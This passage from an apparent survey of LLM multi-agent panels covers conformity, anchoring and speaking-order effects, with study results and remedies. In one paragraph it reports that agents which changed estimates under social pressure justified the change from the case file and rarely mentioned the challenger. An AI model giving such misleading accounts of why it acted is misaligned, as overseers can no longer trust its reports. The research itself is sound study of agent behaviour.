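| With a plausible but wrong solution | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

"Because the evidence is strong" falls between the second and third rows. Empty text that looked like reasoning was more effective than a bare claim for GPT-4o but less effective for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which seems to have treated an empty argument as a bad sign. A specific wrong solution worked best on all three models.

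The rates are higher than an ordinary discussion would produce, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had already seemed easy to mislead. Part of the difference may be due to the length of the longer messages.

### Anchoring on a number

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that anchoring depended on what the model already knew. A suggested number had no effect when gpt-oss-120B estimated quantities that are general knowledge, but the model followed the number almost completely when it estimated facts about invented commodities. That may be sensible, because the suggested number was the only information it had. Rating an essay falls between these cases, because the agent can read the essay but no fact settles whether it deserves a 4 or a 7.

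In the closest experiment to a rating panel, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, had 100 agents rate the same film one after another, from 1 to 10. The films were recent enough that the models could not have seen reviews in training. Some agents had a persona, such as a computer enthusiast who wants to improve their system's performance. Some saw the rating history, given as the average of all earlier ratings. The researchers tried all four combinations of persona and history, with these results for GPT-4o mini and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model.

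| | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| No history | Nearly identical ratings, positive by default | Varied ratings with no trend |
| History | Nearly identical ratings, fixed from the start | Varied ratings at first, then a growing majority |

Agents without personas agreed whether or not they saw the history. They were copies of one model with almost no randomness in their output, so their agreement is not a sign of influence. The history did change the ratings they gave. Agents favoured positive ratings without it, but with it some films received negative ratings from start to finish. The researchers began each sequence with ten random ratings, which may have determined whether the ratings that followed were positive or negative.

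Personas made the agents disagree, and reading the history could then reduce that disagreement. Once one side had a small lead, the average moved in its favour, later agents followed the average, and the lead grew. Zhong and colleagues compare this to the "spiral of silence", a theory that people with minority views keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their agents each had to return a number, so they changed their ratings instead of keeping quiet.

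Zhong and colleagues describe the history-only result as anchoring, but their experiment can't separate anchoring from conformity. The prompt labels the number "Movie average rating" without giving its source. A model could take it for the average rating from thousands of viewers, which would be good evidence about a film. Repeating the experiment with the same number labelled as random would show how much of the effect is anchoring.

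### Disagreement without a number or a reason

In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) removed both the number and the argument. Agents played a senior associate at an audit firm who estimates how much a manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case, the company's managers had set aside $850,000 (0 on Wang's scale), while the audit team expected about $1.95 million (100 on the scale).

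After the agent gave its estimate, someone told it that the estimate was too high or too low and that no further information was available. This person was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer. A neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate controlled for the effect of being asked again.

Wang also measured how agents respond to evidence by giving some of them three documents supporting the managers' figure before their first estimate. The table compares the effect of these documents with the average change after each challenge, in points on the 100-point scale. Negative numbers indicate movement toward the managers' figure.

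| Model | Documents | Partner: too high | Partner: too low | Colleague: too high | Colleague: too low | CFO: too high | CFO: too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −70 | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −49 | −4 | +10 | −4 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −44 | −20 | +30 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | −51 | −52 | +39 | −17 | +29 | 0 | +2 |

The neutral request changed these four models' estimates by three points or less on average, so instability explains very little of the change here. GPT-6 Astra came closest to changing its estimate only in response to evidence. Gemma lowered its estimate as much in response to the partner's opinion alone as it did in response to three documents.

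In nine of the twelve combinations of model and reasoning setting, the partner's challenge moved estimates significantly more than the neutral request did. The colleague's challenge did so in seven, or in three after correcting for multiple tests. The outside reviewer had about as much effect as the colleague, so belonging to the same firm made little difference. Most models resisted only the CFO, who had a stake in the result.

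The challenge contained no number for the agents to anchor on and no argument that could persuade them. The remaining explanation is conformity, in the broad sense that includes treating a colleague's disagreement as information. The experiment has no correct estimate, so it can't show whether the agents should have changed their estimates.

### Majorities

An agent on a panel usually sees more than one other rating. *Do As We Do, Not As You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Six scripted agents answer before the model under test. The conformity rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly alone but gets wrong in the group.

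When all six scripted agents gave the same wrong answer, the rate was 24.4% for GPT-4o and 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. Within the Qwen2 family, the rate fell sharply with size, from 95.3% for the 7B model to 28.9% for the 72B model. GPT-4o's rate rose to 37.9% when the scripted agents had been right in five earlier rounds.

Weng and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the six agents were wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last. Llama-3-70B then gave wrong answers to 69.9% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The researchers call this conformity too, although the model was rejecting the group's answer. When only three of the six agents followed this pattern and the other three were right in the earlier rounds and wrong in the last, the error rate fell to 32.6%.

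Larger majorities generally had more effect, and the effect grew most when the last dissenter was removed. With Qwen2-72B, however, a single dissenter raised the conformity rate from about 30% to 39.9%. Weng and colleagues did not measure how often the models changed their answers when simply asked again, so some of these changes may be instability.

Agents seem to resist a majority when the answer is obvious. Bose repeated a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a group gives a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. Three models followed the group in less than 1% of trials. But when the prompt described the task as a replication of Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83.3% of the time. It may have been reproducing the result from its training data, so prompts used to test conformity should not reveal the test's purpose.

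Controlled tests are a more reliable way to find out why agents changed their ratings than asking them. Weng and colleagues asked two models about cases in which they had changed their answers. Llama-3-70B reported that the other agents had influenced it in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260. In Wang's experiment, agents that revised their estimates usually justified the new figure from the case file and mentioned the challenger in only a minority of cases. Anyone who read only the final justification would think the evidence had persuaded the agent, although the evidence had not changed.

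### Hiding who said what

If agents defer to an answer because it comes from another agent, one remedy is to remove the names. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested this on cases where an agent and its peer had given different answers. They define conformity as the share of these cases in which the agent switches to its peer's answer, and obstinacy as the share in which it repeats its own. The two can add up to less than 1 because the agent may choose a third answer.

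This definition of conformity is broader than the one used so far, since it also counts agents that a good argument persuaded. Choi and colleagues therefore split the gap between the two measures into a part that comes from the agent's beliefs and a part that comes from the labels:

conformity − obstinacy = ((*p* − *s*) + (*u* − *v*)) / *T*

Here *p* and *s* are the strength of the agent's belief in its peer's answer and in its own, *u* and *v* are the extra weights it gives those two answers because of who gave them, and *T* is the sum of all four. Suppose an agent believes more strongly in its own answer (*s* = 3, *p* = 2) but gives its peer's answer more extra weight (*u* = 4, *v* = 1). *T* is 10, so conformity is 0.6 and obstinacy is 0.4, and the agent usually gives up its own answer for its peer's. Beliefs contribute −0.1 to the gap of 0.2, and the extra weights contribute 0.3.

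To remove the second part, Choi and colleagues deleted the labels "your most recent opinion" and "other agents' opinions" and showed both answers in random order. They compared the two versions for five small and medium-sized models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the labels had made agents favour their peer. For Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, hiding them had this effect:

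| | Conformity | Obstinacy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.800 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Without labels | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.024 |

After this change, agents that were right also switched to the wrong answer 64.3% less often when they met a wrong peer. Agents that were wrong switched only 14.9% less often when they met a right peer, so most of the useful corrections still happened.

Hiding the agents' names takes little effort and is worth doing, but it does not make agents independent. With names hidden, Qwen2.5-32B still adopted its peer's answer in about half of all disagreements. In the essay example, the agent would still see a 4 and a 7, and the 7 could act as an anchor. Role prompts can also make hiding names less effective, because a strict examiner's comments may be easy to recognise without a label.

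Names can also carry useful information, because an agent should listen to a real expert, but credentials can mislead. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which counts conformity only on questions a model first solved alone, found that conformity stayed high when a wrong majority had credentials, whatever the model's own standing. Choi and colleagues tested whether anonymity keeps agents from listening to real experts, using a "Doctor" and a general "Assistant". Hiding the labels cut conformity to each by a third. The test is weak evidence about real expertise, because both personas were about 80% accurate on their own, and agents had followed the Assistant more often even when the labels were visible.

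### Public agreement and lost personas

A private rating after the discussion can show whether an agent has adopted the group's view or only repeated it. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) tried this in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* with GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. They gave agents national personas, had groups of five discuss international relations, and asked each agent to answer privately before and after the discussion.

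Some agents voiced the group's opinion in the discussion and then returned to their original one in private. Baltaji and colleagues treat this as conformity under peer pressure. Of the agents that began a debate outnumbered four to one, 46.5% gave their original opinion again at the end.

After debates, 15.6% of the final private opinions had appeared neither in an agent's first answer nor in anything the agents said. The agents can't have adopted these opinions from one another, and instability is the most likely cause.

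The agents also sometimes lost their personas. In 3.1% of debate messages, an agent spoke as a citizen of a country other than its own, usually just after another agent had mentioned that country. The rate was only 0.3% when the instructions asked for collaboration, even though the debate instructions told agents to stand firm. An agent that stops acting as the strict examiner may change its rating for that reason alone, so a panel's designer should check that the agent is still in its role before attributing the change to the other agents' scores.

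### When an agent should move

An agent's move toward other agents' ratings is often reasonable. If two equally accurate raters judge an essay separately and give it a 4 and a 7, both should move to 5.5, even if neither gives a reason. But a rating is evidence only to the extent that the rater formed it independently.

Suppose agents A, B and C are equally accurate. C privately rates an essay 4, then reads that A and B both rated it 7. If A and B judged the essay separately, C's best estimate is the average of the three ratings, 6. If B had no view and copied A, there are only two opinions, and the average is 5.5. If B privately rated the essay 4 and moved to 7 after reading A's rating, the private ratings were 7, 4 and 4, and C should move only to 5. C sees the same two 7s in every case, so it can't tell how far to move unless it knows how B arrived at its rating.

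Agents that run on the same model tend to share errors, even when they rate separately. Moving a rating halfway toward another agent's therefore helps less, though it does no harm.

Arguments differ from ratings because an agent can check them. "The essay has no conclusion" is equally useful whether an agent copied it or noticed it independently, because C can check the essay. "The evidence is strong" gives C much less to check. Unless the message says which evidence is strong and why, C should treat it as little more than another rating of 7.

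## Turn order: speaking first, speaking last

Suppose three agents would privately rate an essay 8, 5 and 5 out of 10. They speak once each, in turn, and every agent after the first averages its private rating with the mean of the ratings it has just read. This invented example shows how much order can matter when nothing else changes.

If the agent with the 8 speaks first, the next agent moves halfway from its own 5 towards 8 and gives a 6.5. The last agent reads an 8 and a 6.5, which average 7.25, and moves halfway from its own 5 to give a 6.125. The panel's mean is 6.875. If the agent with the 8 speaks last, it reads two 5s and comes down to 6.5, so the mean is 5.5.

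| Place of the agent with the 8 | First rating | Second rating | Third rating | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 6.5 | 6.125 | 6.875 |
| Second | 5 | 6.5 | 5.375 | 5.625 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| No discussion | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The agents' private views are the same in every row, but the panel's mark varies by almost 1.4 points. If the pass mark were 6, the essay would pass in one order and fail in the other two.

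### The weight of the first rating

Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the private ratings in order of speaking, and let *a* be the group pull from DeGroot's formula, which is one half in this example. The public ratings are then:

first = *x*₁

second = (1 − *a*)*x*₂ + *a* × first

third = (1 − *a*)*x*₃ + *a* × (first + second) / 2

Averaging the three gives each private rating a weight in the panel's mean:

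weight of *x*₁ = (1 + 1.5*a* + 0.5*a*²) / 3

weight of *x*₂ = (1 − *a*)(1 + 0.5*a*) / 3

weight of *x*₃ = (1 − *a*) / 3

With a pull of one half, the first agent's rating has a weight of 1.875 / 3, or 62.5%, in the mean. It counts once directly, once through the second agent's rating, and twice through the third agent's, because the third agent reads both the first rating and the second, which is partly based on the first. The last agent's private view counts once, at half strength.

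| Pull | First speaker | Second speaker | Third speaker | Mean with the 8 first | Mean with the 8 last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.25 | 46.9% | 28.1% | 25.0% | 6.41 | 5.75 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 20.8% | 16.7% | 6.88 | 5.50 |
| 0.75 | 80.2% | 11.5% | 8.3% | 7.41 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8.00 | 5.00 |

Even a modest pull of 0.25 gives the first speaker almost half the total weight. Another round reduces the effect of turn order only a little. If each agent then moves halfway from its own last rating towards the average of the other two agents' latest ratings, the difference between the agent with the 8 speaking first and speaking last shrinks from 1.375 points to about 1.14.

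### A strong agent before or after two weak ones

Xu and colleagues tested speaking order with panels of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The stronger model spoke either first or last. They ran ten such pairings, including Gemini 3 Flash with two copies of GPT-4o mini, on 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Each agent spoke once per round for four rounds, and the panel settled its answer by majority vote over the last round's answers.

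The researchers measured influence only on questions where the strong and weak models' standalone answers differed and the panel's final answer matched one of the two. These made up about 45% of all questions. The strong agent's influence is the share of these questions on which the panel's final answer matched the strong model's.

| Benchmark | Influence, strong first | Influence, strong last | Accuracy, strong first | Accuracy, strong last |
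|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82% | 63% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75% | 54% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 disciplines) | 81% | 45% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra problems) | 81% | 73% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| All four | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

In all 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark, the strong agent had more influence when it spoke first, but the size of the difference varied a great deal. On SuperGPQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 80% of its disagreements with two copies of its "Lite" version when it spoke first, and 22% when it spoke last. On the algebra problems, turn order made almost no difference for one pairing.

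Accuracy changed much less. It was higher with the strong agent first in 30 combinations, lower in eight and equal in two. Influence shifted by 21 points over 45% of the questions, so order changed which side won on about nine questions in every hundred, but the net gain was just over two correct answers. In many of these cases, the weak agents must have been right, or both sides wrong.

Both orders scored higher than the strong model alone, which scored 62.3%. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, since an agent in a debate answers four times and a model alone answers once.

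One question is what determines the dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to its shaft. When it answered alone, the strong model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, both weak agents chose the thickness of the key before the strong agent's first turn. The strong agent adopted their answer in that turn and never mentioned the shaft's diameter, so the correct answer did not appear in the transcript.

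The order effect was smaller when the strong agent was much better than the weak ones. The average gap in standalone accuracy was 21 points, and in Xu and colleagues' regression, each additional point reduced the effect of order on influence by about 0.39 points. That implies an effect of about 25 points when the models' accuracy differs by 10 points, and about 14 when it differs by 40. Most panels of personas run on a single model, so their agents differ little in ability. If the trend extends that far, order should matter even more for them, but Xu and colleagues did not test such panels.

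### Speaking last, or being outnumbered

An agent that speaks last in these panels is at a disadvantage both because of its position and because it faces two earlier answers. These answers usually match, because they come from copies of the same model running with its randomness turned off. The experiments on majorities showed that agents often abandon a correct answer when everyone before them has given the same wrong one. The 21-point difference could therefore come partly from the size of the majority rather than from the turn order itself.

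A panel with the strong agent in the middle would help separate the two, because that agent would speak second but face only one earlier answer. Xu and colleagues tested only the two orders in which the strong agent spoke first or last. They kept the weak agents next to each other so that the second always replied directly to the first. This makes the comparison cleaner in one respect but does not remove the confound.

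Turn order can matter even when a majority has no extra pull. In the invented example, agents move halfway towards the average whether they have read one rating or two, and the first speaker still ends up with 62.5% of the weight. Order also has large effects in real debates between two agents, where the second speaker never faces a majority. The moral dilemmas below are an example.

### Telling the last speaker to be less agreeable

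Xu and colleagues also tried to restore the strong agent's influence while keeping it last in the turn order. They used prompts based on agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits. The low-agreeableness prompt told an agent to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and to "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". The high-agreeableness prompt told an agent to accommodate the others and favour compromise.

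| Prompt | Strong agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent less agreeable | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Strong agent more agreeable | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Weak agents less agreeable | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Weak agents more agreeable | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | 71.4% | 67.2% |

Prompting the strong agent to be less agreeable recovered a little under half of the influence it had lost by speaking last, and about 70% of the lost accuracy. In the question about the key, the strong agent kept its correct answer, and both weak agents adopted it in the next round. Making the weak agents more agreeable as well gave the strong agent still more influence but lowered accuracy, presumably because the weak agents then gave up some correct answers.

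To use this remedy, the designer must know which agent is stronger, because the same prompt lowered accuracy by 2.4 points when the weak agents received it. A designer who knows this can instead let the strong agent speak first, which requires no extra prompt and gave slightly higher accuracy (68.8%).

The result may also depend on the prompt's wording. In a check on one pairing, Xu and colleagues replaced the detailed instructions with a short prompt that only named the trait. The panel scored 74.2% when the strong agent was less agreeable, the best of the eight personality settings tested with this prompt. But the same pairing had averaged 74.4% in the main experiment with no personality prompt.

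Prompts about extraversion, another of the five traits, had no consistent effect on influence. More extraverted agents mainly wrote longer justifications.

### When the last answer in the list wins

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, appear to have found the opposite. In their debates, later positions had more influence, and accuracy was highest when the correct answers came last.

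Their agents were copies of one model without personas, usually ten at a time. Each agent first solved the problem alone. The program then showed every agent a list of the other agents' solutions and asked for an updated answer. The researchers changed only the order of that list, which was fixed, random, or arranged with all the correct solutions at the start ("Truth First") or at the end ("Truth Last"). They tested nine models on logic puzzles, questions about geometric shapes and mathematics problems.

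Truth Last clearly performed best. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised accuracy on the logic puzzles from 70.4% to 81.8%. The largest gain was 24.4 points, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the shapes task. Stronger models gained less. GPT-4o mini, for example, gained 3.2 points on logic, 4.0 on shapes and nothing on mathematics. All nine models tested are now far behind the best ones.

In one sentence of their 2025 preprint, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues mistakenly state that Truth First performs best. The preprint's figures and the rest of its text indicate that Truth Last does, and the version published at the AAAI conference corrects the error.

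The preprint's appendix contains a more extreme test. For each of three logic puzzles, the researchers collected 40 correct and 40 wrong solutions. They showed all 80 to Qwen2.5-7B and counted how often its updated answer was correct.

| Puzzle | Wrong solutions last | Correct solutions last | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of vehicles | 0% | 94% | 56% |
| Prices of fruit | 4% | 100% | 44% |
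| Books on a shelf | 2% | 78% | 14% |

The model read the same 80 solutions in every column, half of them correct, so it was not following a majority. In the vehicle puzzle, about ten wrong solutions at the end of the list were enough to offset 40 correct ones before them and lower accuracy to about 50%.

These results come from three selected puzzles and an unusually long prompt. The effect was less regular with short lists, which are what most rating panels have. When the model saw one correct solution followed by one wrong one, it was right 6% of the time on the vehicle puzzle and 4% on the book puzzle, but 78% on the fruit puzzle.

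### Why the two findings are compatible

Xu and colleagues change the order in which agents speak, which changes what the later agents write. In Zhang and colleagues' debates, however, every agent finishes its answer before seeing any other, so reordering the answers changes their position in the prompt but not their content.

Both effects can operate in the same discussion. Suppose agents with initial ratings of 8, 5 and 5 respond only to the most recent rating in the transcript. If the agent with the 8 speaks first, the stated ratings are 8, 6.5 and 5.75, and their mean is 6.75. The first speaker still has 58.3% of the weight, compared with 62.5% when agents average everything they have read. The 8 affects the last agent indirectly, because it makes up half the weight of the 6.5 that agent reads.

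A preference for recent text can help even the first speaker in a sequential panel, because later turns largely respond to the opening one. In a list of independent answers, later answers don't respond to the first, so the same preference favors the last answer.

A designer needs to watch for the effects of both speaking first and speaking last. A simultaneous protocol removes the speaking order in the first round, but in the second round each agent still reads the earlier answers in a list, and one answer has to come last.

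### Putting the most popular answer last

Truth Last can't be used in practice because it requires sorting the answers by correctness, and anyone who could do that would not need a panel. Its gains show how much the order of a list can change the result, but they are not an estimate of what a designer can expect to achieve.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a substitute, Multi-Agent Debate Consistency (MADC). After each round, the program scores every agent by how many others gave the same answer, then sorts the list from lowest score to highest. If five agents answer A, three answer B and two answer C, the next list starts with the Cs and ends with the As.

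MADC improved on the fixed list in 24 of the 27 combinations of model and task, and matched it in the other three. The median gain was 1.4 points. Compared with a majority vote over independent answers, which needs no debate, MADC was better in 21 combinations, worse in five and equal in one.

The method relies on the popular answer being right. When the popular answer is wrong, MADC puts it in the most influential speaking position, and a correct minority has even less chance. A small panel also gives the method few answers to compare. The four tests in the preprint showed changes between −1.2 and +2.8 points with three agents, and gains of 1.6 to 9.6 points with ten. If three agents rate an essay 4, 6 and 7, no rating is more popular than another, so a panel of raters would need to be ordered by a different score, such as closeness to the median.

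Sorting the speakers can also increase agreement without improving the answers. On the shapes task, Qwen2.5-3B agents agreed more under Truth First than under a fixed or random order, but were no more accurate.

### Some models follow the first speaker and others do not

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, found that the effect of order depends on which model speaks second as well as on the protocol. They used 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing the ones on which human commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to agree on one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was at fault or that nobody was.

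GPT and Claude agreed in the first round on 66% of the dilemmas when they answered simultaneously, almost 90% when Claude went first, and about 40% when GPT went first. GPT usually adopted Claude's verdict. Claude did not adopt GPT's, and seems to have disagreed more often after reading it than when it answered without seeing it. Gemini behaved like GPT, agreeing with either of the others about 90% of the time when it went second.

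This is hard to square with GPT's behaviour in the simultaneous debates, where it looked like the most stubborn of the three. It changed its first verdict in no more than 3.1% of those dilemmas, compared with 28% to 41% for Claude and Gemini. The researchers used a regression to separate two tendencies that can produce this pattern. It models how likely a model is to choose a given verdict, as the sum of:

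- the model's general preference for that verdict, and how well the verdict suits the dilemma
- inertia, if the model itself gave that verdict in the previous round
- conformity to earlier rounds, multiplied by the number of times the verdict appeared in them
- conformity within the round, multiplied by the number of agents that have just given the verdict

The table shows the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

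| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

An odds ratio of 8.68 means that if GPT would otherwise be equally likely to give either of two verdicts, and another agent has just given one of them, GPT will choose that one about 90% of the time. For Claude, the figure is about 51%. GPT also tends strongly to keep a verdict once it has given one, so it holds its position when it speaks first and follows the other agent when it speaks second.

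A test with simultaneous answers would therefore have been misleading about how GPT behaves in a sequential panel. The same problem could arise with a persona, since an examiner agent that never changes a mark once given may still take its first mark from whoever spoke before it.

When all three models took part in the discussion, they reached consensus on almost every dilemma, but the verdict depended on the speaking order. When GPT went first and Claude third, more than 70% of the dilemmas ended with the verdict GPT tended to give, that the writer was not at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude went second, so speaking first was not enough to sway the verdict if the second speaker countered it.

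"Conformity" in this regression means any move towards an earlier verdict. Some of these moves may reflect persuasion, since the verdicts came with explanations. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, on models that are now old. Moral dilemmas like these have no answer key, so the results show which orders change the verdict but not which order gives better verdicts.

### An effect known since 2023

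Researchers noticed early on that the first speaker has an advantage. Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, had pairs of models discuss which of two answers to a question was better. Both models wrote a private review before the discussion, so the one that followed already had a view. A model was much less likely to change its mind when it led the discussion than when it followed, and GPT-4 never changed its mind when it led. The researchers named this the "discussion ordering effect".

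In this early study, having the stronger model lead didn't always give better results. The pair of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed with the human verdict on 75.0% of 140 questions when GPT-3.5 led and 71.4% when GPT-4 led, a difference of five questions. The pair of GPT-4 and Claude agreed with it on 74.3% when GPT-4 led and 72.9% when Claude led, a difference of two questions. Perhaps going second did little harm because GPT-4 rarely changed its judgement in either position. Xu and colleagues similarly found that turn order had less effect on influence as the gap in ability grew.

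### Would better reasoning remove the effect?

The first speaker's advantage may persist in more capable models, because it may not come from a flaw in the agents. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy give a reason to think so in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*. They simulated groups of 3 to 99 agents that had no cognitive biases and were not language models. Each agent started with a random ranking of three options. The agents announced their rankings in a fixed order, and after each announcement the listeners moved towards the speaker's ranking, moving further the more weight the group gave that speaker. After up to five rounds, a majority vote between each pair of options produced the group's ranking.

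In groups of three, the first speaker's original ranking was the closest to the group's final one, or tied for closest, in 54% of simulations, compared with 25% for an agent that neither spoke first nor had the most weight. In groups of 26 or more, the figures were about 36% and 8%. Having the most weight helped more than speaking first in groups of three, but less in groups of seven. In large groups, it made almost no difference unless the same agent also spoke first.

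As in the essay example, the last agent has already moved towards the others by the time it speaks, so they never fully hear its original view. This happens even if no agent makes a mistake in processing what it hears.

This result comes from simulations, not a mathematical proof, and the agents are "rational" only in a limited sense. They move no further than they need to reach a compromise, but they don't consider where the rankings they hear came from. An agent that considered this could avoid much of the problem. In the essay example, the last agent reads an 8 and a 6.5. If it knows that the second agent moved halfway towards the 8, it can work out that the second agent's private rating was 5. With its own 5, the three private ratings average 6, the same as they would have without any discussion.

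As with the copied 7 in the previous section, this works only if the agent knows how far the others moved, which a transcript rarely shows.

### Rotating or randomising the order

A fixed speaking order can make the panel rank essays wrongly, as well as favouring one agent. Under the original rule, with agent A always speaking first, one essay has private ratings of 8, 5 and 5, which average 6, and a better one has 5, 8 and 8, which average 7. The panel gives the first essay 6.875 and the second 6.125, so the worse essay ranks higher because A prefers it.

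The obvious remedy is to run the panel three times, rotating the agents so that each speaks first, second and third once. In the example, the three runs give 6.875, 5.625 and 5.5, which average exactly 6. The weights of the three positions add up to 100%, so each agent's weight averages one third across the runs. Using only one order and its reverse takes fewer runs but leaves the weights unequal. The agents at the two ends would each average 39.6%, while the middle agent would stay at 20.8%.

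Rotating the speaking order balances each agent's position but not which agent it follows. In the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, agent B comes directly after A twice and never directly after C. This can matter, since Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT changed its verdict more often when it spoke right after Claude. Using all six orders balances both, but requires running the panel six times instead of once.

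Drawing one random order for each essay requires no extra model calls and gives no agent a systematic advantage over many essays, but each essay's mark still depends on the draw. The essay with ratings of 8, 5 and 5 would get a 6.875 a third of the time and a mark below 6 otherwise. One draw per essay is good enough for estimating the average quality of a thousand essays, but not for deciding whether one student passes. Drawing a new order in every round, as Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues did, lets different agents go first in later rounds, but the agent that opened the discussion keeps its advantage.

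Even with more runs, averaging over orders treats agents equally only if they are equally easy to influence. Suppose the agent with the 8 ignores the others, while the agents with the 5s still move halfway. The three rotations then give 6.875, 6.25 and 6, which average 6.375. The stubborn agent has more than a third of the weight when it speaks first or second, and exactly a third when it speaks last. No position gives it less than a third, so rotation can't cancel its extra influence. A strict examiner or an agent with a low-agreeableness prompt may have the same advantage.

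Averaging across turn orders also does not restore the agents' independence. The private ratings in the example are 3 points apart, but the public ones are at most 1.875 points apart in each of the three orders, so the agents still appear to agree more than they did in private. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the agents share, because the error is present in every order.

Rotation also requires extra runs, which are worthwhile only if the discussion adds something that private ratings lack, such as a flaw that one agent noticed and the others can verify. In the example, nine ratings from three discussions give the same 6 that three private ratings would have given.

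For most panels, an arrangement that takes less computation is to collect the first ratings simultaneously and then shuffle the list of replies separately for each reader. No agent then speaks first, and the same agent isn't always last in the list. This shouldn't be expected to raise accuracy by itself, because Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between random and fixed lists.

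A designer who wants to keep a sequential protocol can test how much the marks depend on turn order by running a sample of essays twice, with the same agent first in one run and last in the other. Repeating one of these runs with the order unchanged shows how much the marks vary even when the order stays the same. If reversing the order changes the marks no more than repeating it does, the panel can keep its fixed order.

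## Fixed roles: which persona the group's score follows

Even when the speaking order rotates so that every agent takes the same positions, a role prompt can give one agent more influence than another. It can do so in three ways.

When a strict examiner and a lenient one mark the phone essay together, the strict role can lower the panel's mark in three ways. It can lower the agent's first score, say from the 3 it would give without a persona to a 2. It can make the agent less willing than the lenient examiner to change its score. Other agents may also defer to it, giving its mark more weight because an "examiner" awarded it. A transcript rarely shows which of these effects lowered the mark.

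DeGroot's formula shows how they combine. Suppose that in each round the strict agent moves a fraction *p* of the way to the lenient agent's score, and the lenient agent moves a fraction *q* of the way to the strict agent's. If they keep going, they meet at:

agreed score = (*q* × strict first score + *p* × lenient first score) / (*p* + *q*)

If the strict agent first gives a 2 and the lenient agent a 4, they meet at 3 when both fractions are 0.3. If *p* is 0.1 for the strict agent and *q* is 0.4 for the lenient one, they meet at 2.4, and the strict agent's first score has 80% of the weight. The low *p* reflects the strict agent's stubbornness, while *q* combines the lenient agent's general flexibility with its deference to this particular colleague. To separate those two, the lenient agent must be sent the same message under a different name.

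### Strict and lenient judges

Song and colleagues ran the most direct test on ratings. Their panels marked 600 Korean essays for content, organisation and expression, and 700 English summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, all from 1 to 5. Each panel had a strict judge and a lenient judge, both played by the same model. The six models tested were GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5. Each judge first rated the text alone, then revised its score four times, each time after reading the other's previous score and reasons. Neither judge went first, so turn order cannot explain the results. The panel's score is the average of the two final scores.

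The researchers compared this panel with a single judge without a persona, the strict judge alone, a panel of two neutral judges, and a strict–lenient panel whose members could not see each other's scores. An appendix adds the lenient judge alone. The table gives averages over the six models.

| | Essays: mean | RMSE | Spearman | Summaries: mean | RMSE | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 3.49 | | | 4.29 | | |
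| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.94 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.67 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.23 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Neutral panel | 3.25 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.96 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict–lenient panel | 2.90 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.83 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict–lenient panel, scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.040 | 0.399 | 3.67 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

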